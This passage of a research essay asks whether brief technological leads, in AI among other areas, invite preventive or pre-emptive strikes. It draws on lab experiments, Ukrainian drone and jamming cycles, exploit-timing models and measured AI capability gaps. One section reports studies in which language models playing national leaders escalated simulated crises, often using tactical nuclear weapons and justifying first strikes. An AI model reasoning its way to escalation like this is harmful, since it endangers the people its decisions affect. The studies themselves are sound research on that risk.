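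*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) varied more of the conditions in an experiment with 470 students in Nanjing. Their game has two stages, each with ten tokens to divide. A rising player makes an offer at each stage, and a declining player accepts it or fights for all 20 tokens. Fighting costs each side five tokens. The declining player wins 80 per cent of fights in the first stage and 30 per cent in the second.

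The declining player gets 11 tokens on average by fighting at once (80 per cent of 20, minus 5). The rising player can hand over at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to give anything in the second, so the theory predicts war every time. Each of the other versions changes one feature.

| Version of the game | Predicted rate of preventive war | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 100% | 57% |
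| Declining player wins 70% of early fights, not 80% | 0% | 41% |
| Rising player's second-stage offer is binding | 0% | 44% |
| Players can chat for two minutes first | 100% | 29% |
| Same two players meet in all 20 rounds | 100% | 37% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 100% | 72% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 0% | 27% |

The students fought less often than predicted in games where the theory predicts war, and they sometimes fought even when it predicts peace. Confusion could explain some of this, since people choosing at random would also fight at a rate between the two extremes. But the changes in power, cost and commitment all moved the rate of fighting in the predicted direction, and the declining players seem to have understood their problem. They ignored the rising player's non-binding promises about the second stage, and were right to, since rising players who reached that stage in the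 basic game offered less than half a token on average.

Talking helped, although in theory it should have made no difference. In the basic game, players whose power was declining rejected an offer of five tokens 66 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent after a chat, apparently because many pairs had agreed to split both stages equally. These students knew each other's exact strength and had nothing to hide, which is rarely true of rival governments.

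The version with costly fighting is the closest to a confrontation between nuclear powers. Preventive wars almost disappeared in its later rounds, after rising players had learned to offer everything they could and declining players had learned to accept. The 27 per cent average comes mostly from the earlier rounds, when players lacked this practice, as governments in a nuclear crisis would.

A growing economy may also make peace easier. Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, paired 296 students for 21 periods in which the balance of strength gradually shifted from 80–20 in favour of one player to 80–20 in favour of the other. In each period, the players shared a sum of money equally unless one of them issued a challenge. A challenge destroyed a tenth of the money, cost the challenger a further 1 per cent and divided the rest according to strength. The theory predicts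 conflict in 76 per cent of periods, whether the sum grows or shrinks. The actual rate was 74 per cent when the sum shrank, 68 per cent when it stayed the same and 58 per cent when it grew.

The first move had lasting effects. Pairs that clashed in the first period clashed in 78 per cent of the later ones, compared with 38 per cent for pairs that began peacefully. Because a challenge in this game settles only one period's division and leaves the rival just as strong in the next, the result is better evidence about repeated disputes than about a war to stop a rival's rise.

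### Striking first out of fear

A different game removes the shift in power and leaves only the fear of attack. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi invented it for *Preemptive strike* (2013) to test whether people would attack when neither side had anything to gain. The follow-up study *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) gives the details of both experiments.

In the 2013 version, two players each start with 1,500 yen and may press a button within 60 seconds. If neither presses it, both keep the full amount. The first to press pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and the ability to press. Almost half the players attacked. When only one player had a working button, one in 26 used it. A spiteful player would have attacked a defenceless opponent too, so fear was a much more important motive than spite.

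Whether this fear was reasonable depends on how many others attack. Let *q* be the chance that the other player attacks, and suppose two attackers are equally likely to be first. Then:

expected payoff from waiting = 1,500 − 1,000q
expected payoff from attacking = 1,400 − 450q

Attacking is better if *q* is above 18 per cent. The players had real money at stake, and so many of them attacked that attacking was the better choice, even though everyone would have earned more if nobody had attacked. This is the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

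In the 2017 study, 176 students in Japan each started with 1,000 yen, and an attack took away only 500. By the same calculation, attacking now is worthwhile only if *q* is above 33 per cent. The attack rate fell to 19 per cent, so the students who still attacked would on average have done better to wait. This fits the theory that a less damaging first strike makes attacks less likely, although the time limit and the group of students had also changed.

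In the 2013 game, nearly everyone who attacked did so within the first second. The rules made speed decisive, and players who feared an attack saw no point in waiting to learn more. The experiments didn't vary the time limit separately, so they can't show whether a longer one would have led to fewer attacks.

Many people will choose a less harmful way to protect themselves if one is available. *War or Peace?*, an experiment with American, Chinese and Japanese participants, added a second button for a purely defensive strike. More than half of those who had pressed the original, harmful button switched to the new one, whatever the other player's nationality. Only 15 per cent of the Chinese participants stayed with the harmful strike against a Japanese opponent, and 24 per cent of the Japanese participants did so against a Chinese opponent.

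### What players do with a small lead

The experiment closest to the claim about short leads is an arms race game played by 228 Australian students. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, paired the students for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earns a few dollars and may buy one "rocket" for A$1. Either player may pay A$1.50 to strike. If the striker has more rockets, the other player loses all earlier earnings and nine-tenths of later ones, and can never strike back. A strike ruins both players if they have the same number of rockets, and only the striker if the striker has fewer.

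Striking earns nothing, so the theory predicts no strikes and no rockets at all.

| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start, each sees the other's rockets | 29 | 45% |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 29 | 10% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% |
| Half-rocket head start, plus trade in every round | 26 | 27% |

When both players started level and could see each other's rockets, one of them pulled ahead in 17 pairs. The leader struck in 13 of those pairs, and in nine it struck as soon as it was one rocket ahead. Leaders probably had reasons to strike besides fear, since striking cost less than buying two more rockets, and a leader who expected the rival to keep buying could save money by ending the race.

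The half-rocket head start also created a deadline like the one a temporary leader faces in the bargaining models. Nine leaders struck in the first round. Four others neither struck nor bought a rocket in that round, and their rivals overtook them and later destroyed them. A player with a lead that small had to keep buying rockets to stay ahead, strike while ahead, or trust the other player.

A large gap may be safer than a small one. Of the nine pairs that stayed at peace despite the head start, seven had a gap of at least one and a half rockets, while 15 of the 21 strikes came when the gap was half a rocket. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nine of those 15 strikes came in the first round, when the gap could only be half a rocket. The players also created the larger gaps themselves, and those who were content to stay far behind may already have been more peaceful.

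Hiding the rockets prevented nearly all the strikes. One player was ahead in 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, but neither player knew it and nobody in those pairs struck. All three strikes in this version ruined both players, and one striker later said it had been a mistake. This result may be consistent with Debs and Monteiro's argument that secret arming causes wars, because in this game an attacker who wrongly believes it is ahead destroys itself. Uncertainty about who leads in AI might deter an attack that works only for the leader. It would do less to deter sabotage, which a state can carry out even when it is behind.

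Trade reduced the share of pairs in which a player struck from 70 to 27 per cent. It let the two players divide A$7 in each round if they agreed on how to split it. If they didn't agree, each kept only their own earnings for the round, which were between A$1.70 and A$3.40. A strike ended the chance to trade for both players. Players who could trade still spent about as much on rockets as those who couldn't.

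The rules guarantee that even half a rocket's lead is decisive, that the strike succeeds and that nobody retaliates. The experiment therefore shows how people may behave if they believe a small lead is decisive, but it can't show whether a small lead in AI would be decisive. The players also risked only their earnings, which averaged about A$31.50, and didn't answer to a cabinet, allies or voters.

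### Role-played AI races

Role-play exercises are closer to real politics, because players can negotiate, spy, pass laws and form alliances. The best-known exercise about an AI race is *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play governments and AI companies and decide how to develop AI and respond to rivals. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. It reports that races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international co-operation.

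Those 43 games were workshops, not a controlled experiment. The organisers didn't give some teams a lead of days and others a lead of years and compare how often their rivals attacked. The lessons come from the facilitators' judgement, and the designers decided beforehand which technologies were possible and how dangerous they were. If a game lets the first team to reach advanced AI dominate the rest, players have good reason to race, whether or not the real technology would give the winner that much power. The games can still reveal options and misunderstandings that a simple model leaves out.

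RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes exercises on a different kind of AI crisis. Participants played senior American officials who had to respond to a major cyberattack before they knew whether a foreign state or an AI system was responsible. The exercises are useful practice for making decisions with poor information, but they don't test how a government would respond to a rival with a slight lead.

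### Language models as leaders

Researchers can run a simulated crisis many times if language models play all the parts. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models control eight imaginary countries for 14 one-day turns. On every turn, each country chose from a list of actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, an early version of GPT-4 without safety training. They ran each model ten times starting in peace, ten times after an invasion and ten times after a cyberattack.

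All five models escalated to some degree, often by building up their forces, and in ways that were hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare, and GPT-4-Base was the most prone to them. Some models justified their choices by the need to deter others or strike first. The study didn't vary how long the models had to decide or give one country a temporary technological lead, so it offers only indirect evidence about short leads.

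Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in about 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence.

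Payne varied time pressure by setting a deadline in some games and leaving others open-ended. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained without a deadline but became far more aggressive as one approached. This fits the worry that a leader will take greater risks when an opportunity is about to end. But 21 games, divided among three models and several scenarios, are too few to separate the effect of a deadline from the effects of the opponent and the story. A deadline in a game also differs from a short technological lead because the players know exactly when the game will end.

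Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about nuclear war, and they don't die if they lose. They may treat a crisis as a game to be won, or change their behaviour when the wording of the instructions changes slightly, so it is essential to compare them with people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave an imaginary crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models simulating the same teams. The experts and the models often agreed on the broad response, but they differed in the particular actions they chose, and the models could be more aggressive. Until researchers run Payne's scenarios with human players, nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the crisis and how much from the models.

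## Observation of current conflicts: drones, jamming and cyber operations

Russia and Ukraine have competed for short technological leads since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Both armies depend on cheap drones and change their equipment so often that an advantage may last only a few weeks. Their leaders face real danger, unlike the players in an experiment. But most of these leads come from modest improvements, such as a better radio, so the war is weaker evidence about a lead in a completely new technology.

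### The cycle of measure and countermeasure

The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from its camera and usually crashes into the target. Most FPV drones need a radio link, which the enemy can jam by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Suppose a Ukrainian workshop moves its drones to a frequency that Russian jammers don't cover. At first, most of the drones get through. Russian specialists then record the new signal, or take apart a drone that failed to explode, and adjust their jammers to block the new frequency. Once enough Russian units have the adjusted jammers, the workshop has to change frequency again.

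A side that falls behind in this cycle suffers heavy losses. In the second year of the war, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"* reports that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every ten kilometres of front.

Estimates of the cycle's length vary because they measure different things. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute (quoted in Kyiv Post, citing the New York Times) thinks a new weapon is most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge, and that a radio lasts about three months before its users have to reprogram or replace it. Breaking Defense reports that Ukrainian and NATO experts at an electronic warfare conference said equipment needs an upgrade about every eight weeks. Broader changes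 in how an army fights take longer. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) estimates that Russian changes follow Ukrainian innovations by three to six months.

These are specialists' estimates rather than measurements, and none is shorter than two weeks. Individual repairs can be faster. A senior American defence official told The Washington Post in 2024 that the Pentagon and weapons manufacturers had sometimes provided solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples.

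A rough calculation shows why such advantages don't easily add up to victory. Suppose each side upgrades its drones every eight weeks and enjoys two weeks of peak performance after each upgrade. Each is then at its peak a quarter of the time. If the upgrades happen independently, Ukraine is at its peak while Russia isn't about 19 per cent of the time, and Russia has the same advantage equally often. The rest of the time, neither side has this advantage.

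### GPS-guided shells and bombs

Guided weapons provide better evidence because Ukrainian observers counted the hits. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates the gun crew enters before firing. In flight, the shell estimates its position from its movements and corrects the estimate with GPS signals. A jammer can drown out those signals, and a more sophisticated transmitter can replace them with false ones.

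The shell's hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August, according to New York Times figures cited by Kyiv Post. The figures cover nearly 3,000 shells that Ukraine fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The Washington Post reports a similar fall, from more than 50 per cent to less than 10. The New York Times and The Washington Post both relied on confidential Ukrainian assessments, so neither report independently confirms the other.

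The 6 per cent hit rate is a rough estimate, because Ukrainian gunners fired far fewer of the shells later in the period and observers didn't see where many of them landed. It also doesn't quite match the reported cost of a successful strike, which rose about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million. A fall in the hit rate from 55 to 6 per cent would raise that cost about ninefold.

Jamming may not explain the whole decline. Kyiv Post points out that some crews may have skipped part of the slow programming, and that an error in the target's height can make a shell miss even when GPS works. Guided shells from other countries, including some that don't use GPS, also became less accurate. Still, Ukrainian troops had largely stopped using Excalibur by the time the United States stopped supplying it.

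The American JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary aircraft bomb into a guided one, went through the cycle faster:

- **February 2023:** Ukraine began using the bombs, which surprised Russia.
- **Within weeks:** Russian jamming caused misses of between 20 metres and more than a kilometre.
- **May 2023:** the United States and the manufacturers delivered a more resistant guidance system.
- **July 2023:** the hit rate fell to a new low after Russia increased its jamming.

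Russia's countermeasure weakened the JDAM but did not make it useless. The bombs still hit their targets more than 60 per cent of the time for much of the year, according to the same assessments.

Ukraine also found ways to manage without perfect guidance. Its forces used drones to destroy jammers before firing rockets, and its commanders asked for old unguided cluster rockets, which cover a wide area and so can still hit something when they land off target. The American GBU-39 small-diameter bomb hit its target nearly 90 per cent of the time when aircraft dropped it, but the ground-launched version did so badly that Ukraine stopped using it in 2024. Militarnyi's *Not Just HIMARS* reports that the United States then upgraded the bombs to resist jamming and prepared to send them back.

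Hardware slows this part of the cycle because an army can't refit its rocket launchers in the day it can take an engineer to write a software fix. According to Army Times' *US, allies rush to refit their big guns with GPS protections*, some European countries shipped their launchers to the United States, where workers would take them apart, fit better protection against jamming and reassemble them.

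### Drones on a cable

A fibre-optic drone has no radio link to jam. It unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands and the camera's pictures as light. RBC-Ukraine's *Electronic warfare fails* adds that receivers can't detect the drone by its signals and that radar helps only partially because the drone is so small and flies so low.

Russia was the first to use cable-guided FPV drones, in 2024, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025). Armies had already guided missiles by wire for decades. Ukraine copied the idea, and the Atlantic Council reports that it now leads in some respects, with one unit using a model that can reach about 40 kilometres.

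Under the timing test, Russia's window closed once Ukraine had enough fibre-optic drones of its own. Those drones endangered Russian supply trucks but didn't make Ukrainian trucks any safer. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* cites a Ukrainian official who said Russian drones, particularly fibre-optic ones, were controlling the roads to several towns in Donetsk, even though no Russian troops were on those roads. This made it hard to deliver food and medicine.

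Defence against fiber-optic drones has been slow because it relies on physical means. In August 2025, Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* found no countermeasure Ukraine could use at scale, and soldiers were shooting at the drones with shotguns. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*, Ukraine set up a school for shooters, and troops hung nets and wire over roads to entangle low-hovering drones.

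Nets became the main defence for roads. NPR (2026) reports that the Ukrainian government planned to cover some 2,500 miles (about 4,000 kilometres) of front-line road by the end of 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has netted over 1,000 kilometers of road* (2026) reports that crews had built 1,066 kilometres of protection since the start of the year, including 325 kilometres since the start of June. That is about a quarter of the planned length, and it came roughly two years after the first fibre-optic drones appeared. The nets also protect against radio-controlled drones, so Ukraine would have needed many of them even without fibre-optic drones.

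Copying fibre-optic drones proved faster than countering them, the reverse of what happened with chlorine in 1915. A state that is first to use such a weapon may make conditions worse for its own army as well as the enemy's. By April 2026 the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah was adopting the drones too, according to RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026).

### Local battles and the wider war

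None of these advantages has ended the war, even though drones cause most of the casualties at the front. Part of the reason is distance. An army that advanced two kilometres a day from Donetsk during a two-week advantage would gain 28 kilometres and still be hundreds of kilometres from Kyiv. Even that pace is hard to reach, because to exploit a gap an army has to gather troops and vehicles, which gives the enemy's remaining drones and artillery a large target. A new radio also takes time to reach every unit on a front more than a thousand kilometres long.

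In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine made a surprise attack on Russia's long-range bomber bases with drones it had smuggled deep into the country. Defense.info gives a range of 13 to 41 aircraft destroyed or damaged. Ukraine had prepared for about a year and a half, and the attack was over within a day. It resembled Israel's attack on Egypt's airfields in 1967, but Israel had an army ready to advance with little threat from Egypt's air force, while Ukraine had no such force to follow the drones. Russia went on bombing Ukrainian cities.

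The evidence for a larger effect is better for 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* credits drones with much of Ukraine's recent progress on land and at sea. It attributes 75 to 85 per cent of front-line casualties to drones, and describes Ukraine's ability to make precise strikes in very large numbers as the new element that spring. Ukraine hit radar and jamming sites, command posts and supply routes, which forced Russian troops to spread out and made it harder for them to communicate.

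If this account is right, drone innovation changed the course of the war, at least for a time. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) claim that, in the earlier years, Ukraine's skill with drones contributed significantly to halting the invasion. Both claims concern an advantage that Ukraine kept renewing over months or years, with factories and trained pilots behind it. The fighting continued into the summer of 2026, when Ukraine was still hanging nets over its roads.

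The Australian Army Research Centre draws a similar lesson for other countries in *Drones in Modern Warfare*, which concludes that states with a faster innovation cycle are best placed to keep an edge over rivals of similar strength. Being a week ahead once probably won't matter much, but being a week faster in every cycle could matter a great deal over several years.

### A weapon that spoils

Hours matter more in cyber operations, because an attacker doesn't have to build thousands of weapons or move them to a front. Many attacks depend on a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's owner never intended. If the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw, specialists call a method of exploiting it a "zero-day exploit", because the maker has had no days to repair it.

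An exploit works until someone fixes the software flaw it relies on, which could happen at any time for reasons unrelated to the attacker. Using the exploit makes a fix much more likely. The fix, or patch, can make the exploit useless everywhere that people install it, and no countermeasure in Ukraine has had that effect on a type of drone.

Many exploits have lasted much longer than a few hours. *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), by Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev, gives several benchmarks. The average attack with a zero-day exploit lasted 312 days. Of the hundreds of flaws that researchers found in two web browsers over three years, other people independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent. About 30 per cent of publicly known flaws still had no patch after a month.

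These figures are more than a decade old and date from a period when people did nearly all the searching for vulnerabilities. They suggest that a state with a good collection of secret exploits has usually had months to decide when to use them.

### The timing of surprise

*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) studied this problem before cyber weapons existed. It considered double agents, broken codes and new weapons, all of which a government may lose by using them. Britain had to choose between using and saving its foil strips in 1943. In Axelrod's example of a dice game, a player who exploits every chance wins $7 on average, while one who waits for a three or better wins $8.25. One who holds out for a six loses $3, because waiting costs money.

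Axelrod and Iliev adapted the idea to cyber conflict. Their model depends on two probabilities:

- **Persistence (P)** is the chance that an exploit will still work in the next period if its owner doesn't use it.
- **Stealth (S)** is the chance that it will still work in the next period if its owner does use it.

The owner knows what is at stake today but not what will be at stake later. The best policy is to choose a threshold and use the exploit only when the stakes reach it. The exploit's value is then:

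V = hG / [(1 − wP) + hw(P − S)]

Here *h* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, *G* is the average gain when they do, and *w* is how much a gain in the next period is worth today.

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 for a minor dispute to 6 for a war, and a gain next year is worth 90 per cent of the same gain today. Using the exploit halves its chance of surviving the year, so if its persistence (the chance it survives unused) is 80 per cent, its stealth (the chance it survives use) is 40 per cent. An owner who waits for a 3 or better acts in four years out of six on average and gains an average of 4.5 each time, so the exploit's value is 3 / (0.28 + 0.24), or about 5.8.

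The table gives the exploit's value for several thresholds. In each column, the highest figure marks the best policy.

| Use the exploit when the stakes are at least | Persistence 10% | Persistence 80% | Persistence 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | 3.66 | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 5.77 | 7.50 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 5.43 | 7.69 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

An owner who is sure that an unused exploit will last should save it for stakes of 4 or more, but one who expects to lose it anyway should use it immediately, even in a minor dispute. Early use also makes more sense if the exploit is stealthy, because the owner can probably use it again. Waiting makes more sense when enormous stakes are possible but rare, so a country that sees few attacks in peacetime may underestimate what its rivals could do in a war.

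A state with a short lead in AI has a reason to use its exploits now if it believes that its rival's AI will find and repair the same flaws within days, because the exploits would then have very little persistence. Axelrod and Iliev made the same argument about the growing market for zero-day exploits, in which more searching makes each exploit less durable and so more likely to be used early. The table also shows that an exploit with 10 per cent persistence is worth less than half as much as one that lasts. Better defenders could thus make cyber weapons less valuable but increase the temptation to use them quickly.

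The model has only one attacker and leaves out any exploits the victim has. Axelrod and Iliev recognised that a two-sided version would be more realistic. A state that expected an equally damaging reply would need higher stakes before it attacked.

### Four cases

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four cases. The first was Stuxnet, a computer worm generally attributed to the United States and Israel that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It stayed hidden for 17 months and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges. They judged its stealth good, its persistence poor and the stakes high. Under the model, that combination favors immediate use, and Stuxnet was apparently used immediately. Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months, and the total delay was probably about six months.

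Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco was not very stealthy. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the haste to Iran's wish to show that it would not remain passive after Stuxnet. In their third case, Chinese military hackers spied on foreign companies and governments year after year when little was at stake. This makes sense if the hackers expected many targets not to notice.

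In the fourth case, which did not involve computers, China cut off exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need. It did so in September 2010, while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Axelrod and Iliev thought China had wasted a powerful weapon on a minor dispute, because other countries then invested in their own mines. But this weakened China's position less than they expected. China still dominated the industry in 2025, when it restricted exports again to gain leverage in a trade conflict with the United States.

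These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Axelrod and Iliev judged persistence and stealth after the event, and suitable guesses about these can make almost any decision look sensible. For Stuxnet, they inferred poor persistence from its use of four zero-day exploits. But if each of these had been as durable as the browser flaws, all four would have had a better than 90 per cent chance of surviving a year. *Assessing the Intentions and Timing of Malware* (Maheux, 2014) later sorted eight pieces of malware by persistence and stealth and combined the result with their model. That sample is also small, and it includes only attacks that were discovered, so the stealthiest ones are missing.

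### What AI changed in 2026

In 2026 AI systems became much better at finding and exploiting flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures this on simulated computer networks. One test requires a 32-step attack to take full control of a company network. In April 2026 the institute reported that an early version of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to finish the test. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The test had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the result is better evidence about weakly protected companies than about a defence ministry.

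Anthropic and American intelligence agencies then used Mythos to look for flaws in highly secure government networks, and it found some within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic spying, Senator Mark Warner said that the model had needed only hours to get into nearly all of the government's classified systems. But the official who spoke to the Associated Press cautioned that finding the flaws within hours did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

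Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by limiting who could use Mythos. Its Project Glasswing brought together large technology companies and others to secure critical software. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that the company later expanded access to 150 organisations in 15 countries. President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developers agree.

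A head start helps defenders only if it lasts long enough for people to install the patches. If 30 per cent of known flaws remain unpatched after a month, and defenders patch a constant share of the remaining flaws each day, they close only about 4 per cent on the first day and 11 per cent in the first three. A month's lead would therefore help a lot, but a one-day lead would be almost useless for defence unless AI also made patching much faster.

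The length of the head start is uncertain. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many of them already used other models for security work. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* puts the best open-source models less than a year behind the leading systems. Anyone can download an open-source model, so restricted access preserves the lead only until these models catch up.

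Political disputes can also interrupt access to AI models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two latest models, and the company disabled them for all customers in response. Cybersecurity executives complained that this took useful tools away from defenders. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) also cites a New York Times report that the NSA had lost access to Mythos during the dispute.

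According to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which retells another New York Times report, the NSA was using Mythos again by August. The agency was reportedly using it to test American military networks and to search for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. One former official compared giving it up to "unilateral disarmament". But the NSA was still testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, so even its users apparently didn't know how large their advantage was.

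Using one AI model for both defense and attack creates a conflict when the United States and its target run the same software. If the NSA tells the manufacturer about a flaw, the patch protects American networks but also stops the agency from exploiting the flaw abroad. If the NSA keeps quiet, American networks stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw, and that risk grows as more states get AI capable of finding it.

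### What a state could do with a few days

If a state got a model that could break into most of its rival's networks two days before the rival got an equally good one, it could field the model almost immediately. This is a better case for the idea that short leads can matter than any physical weapon in Ukraine.

A state with a two-day lead would still have to know what to attack. A flaw in a common program may get an attacker into a thousand offices, but the attacker may still not know which machine controls a power station or how to keep that station offline. Agents can spend months mapping a network beforehand, and a state that had done this would get much more out of its two days, though part of its advantage would then come from the earlier spying.

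Some important systems may also be out of an attacker's reach because they are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Saudi Aramco kept its critical infrastructure on isolated networks, and the 2012 attack never got to it. Isolation can fail, as it did when Stuxnet reached the plant at Natanz. But getting a program across such a gap usually requires a person, a delivery or a mistake, and an attacker can't count on any of these happening within hours.

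The damage can last longer than the lead. If the rival needed four days to clean up, as Aramco did, a two-day lead would cause four days of disruption. A whole country might need longer, because the same specialists would have to repair many systems at once, perhaps without reliable electricity or telephones. Replacing destroyed equipment takes even longer, as it did in Iran. Even so, a government whose computers are down for a week still has its territory, its army and most of its industry.

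For that reason, the attacker needs other forces ready to move. About an hour before its invasion in February 2022, Russia attacked a commercial satellite network that the Ukrainian army used, disabling tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Russian troops were already at the border, well placed to take advantage. But Ukrainian forces found other ways to communicate, and the assault on Kyiv failed within weeks. The cyberattack helped open the invasion but couldn't make up for the army's later mistakes.

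By the third day, the rival has its own model, and at the patching rate above, the leader has repaired less than a tenth of the known flaws in its own networks. An open society with more of its economy online than its rival could easily lose more from the exchange than it gained from the first strike. Leaving aside an attack on nuclear command, which raises separate technical problems, a nuclear-armed rival could also retaliate by other means.

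Sabotage is a more promising use of a short lead. The leader could ignore the rival's army and attack the computers that the rival needs to build its own model. If this delayed the rival by six months, as Stuxnet may have delayed Iran, a two-day lead would become a six-month one. A rival that had kept copies of its model and code on disconnected storage, which is cheap, might be back at work within days, but wrecked chips would be much harder to replace. A rival that knew who was responsible would also have six months to decide how to respond.

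## Measurements of the AI lead and of the time needed to turn it into military power

Testers have found gaps of months between the leading AI developers and their rivals, and nobody has measured an AI lead of two days. These gaps are between release dates, so they are only a rough guide to leads in invention and give almost no information about leads in fielding.

### Open, Chinese and unreleased models

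People use "the AI lead" to mean at least three different gaps:

- **Closed and open models.** Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service, while anyone can download and run an open-weight model.
- **American and Chinese models.** This gap overlaps with the one above, because the strongest open models of 2026 are Chinese. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is American and open, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is Chinese and closed.
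- **Released and unreleased models.** Developers and governments may have better models than the ones outsiders can test.

Three organisations supply most of the figures. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills and published its comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the American government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open model that a Beijing company released in June 2026.

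| Source | Comparison | Tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models behind best closed models, since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models behind American models, since 2023 | General | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro behind closed models | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 behind American models | General | 6 months |
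| CAISI | GLM-5.2 behind American models | Cyber | 4 months |

Testers use the same basic method each time. They find an older model that did about as well as the new one and count the months between the two releases. The measured gap depends heavily on which tests they use.

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, trails the frontier vary with the evaluator and the test. Its developer acknowledged a gap of three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. AISI put it five months behind on 70 short cyber tasks. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier, so its lag there was more than seven months. The American government's overall estimate was eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

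Published tests may also make followers look better than they are, because developers can train their models on similar questions. CAISI has a private programming test in which a model must rewrite a tool in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a well-known public programming test, they scored 75 and 81. The private test covers only one kind of work, so it can't show that the true gap is larger everywhere.

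AISI's comparison also used simulated networks with no defenders. It probably underestimates the open models slightly, because the testers made no special effort to get the best out of them. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought unusually large advances in hacking. The gap had narrowed by June 2026, from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from October 2026 that puts the best open model six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

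Press accounts give a much wider range of estimates. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) in a test by Arena, a company that asks people which of two answers they prefer. Before that, American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had already judged that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely".

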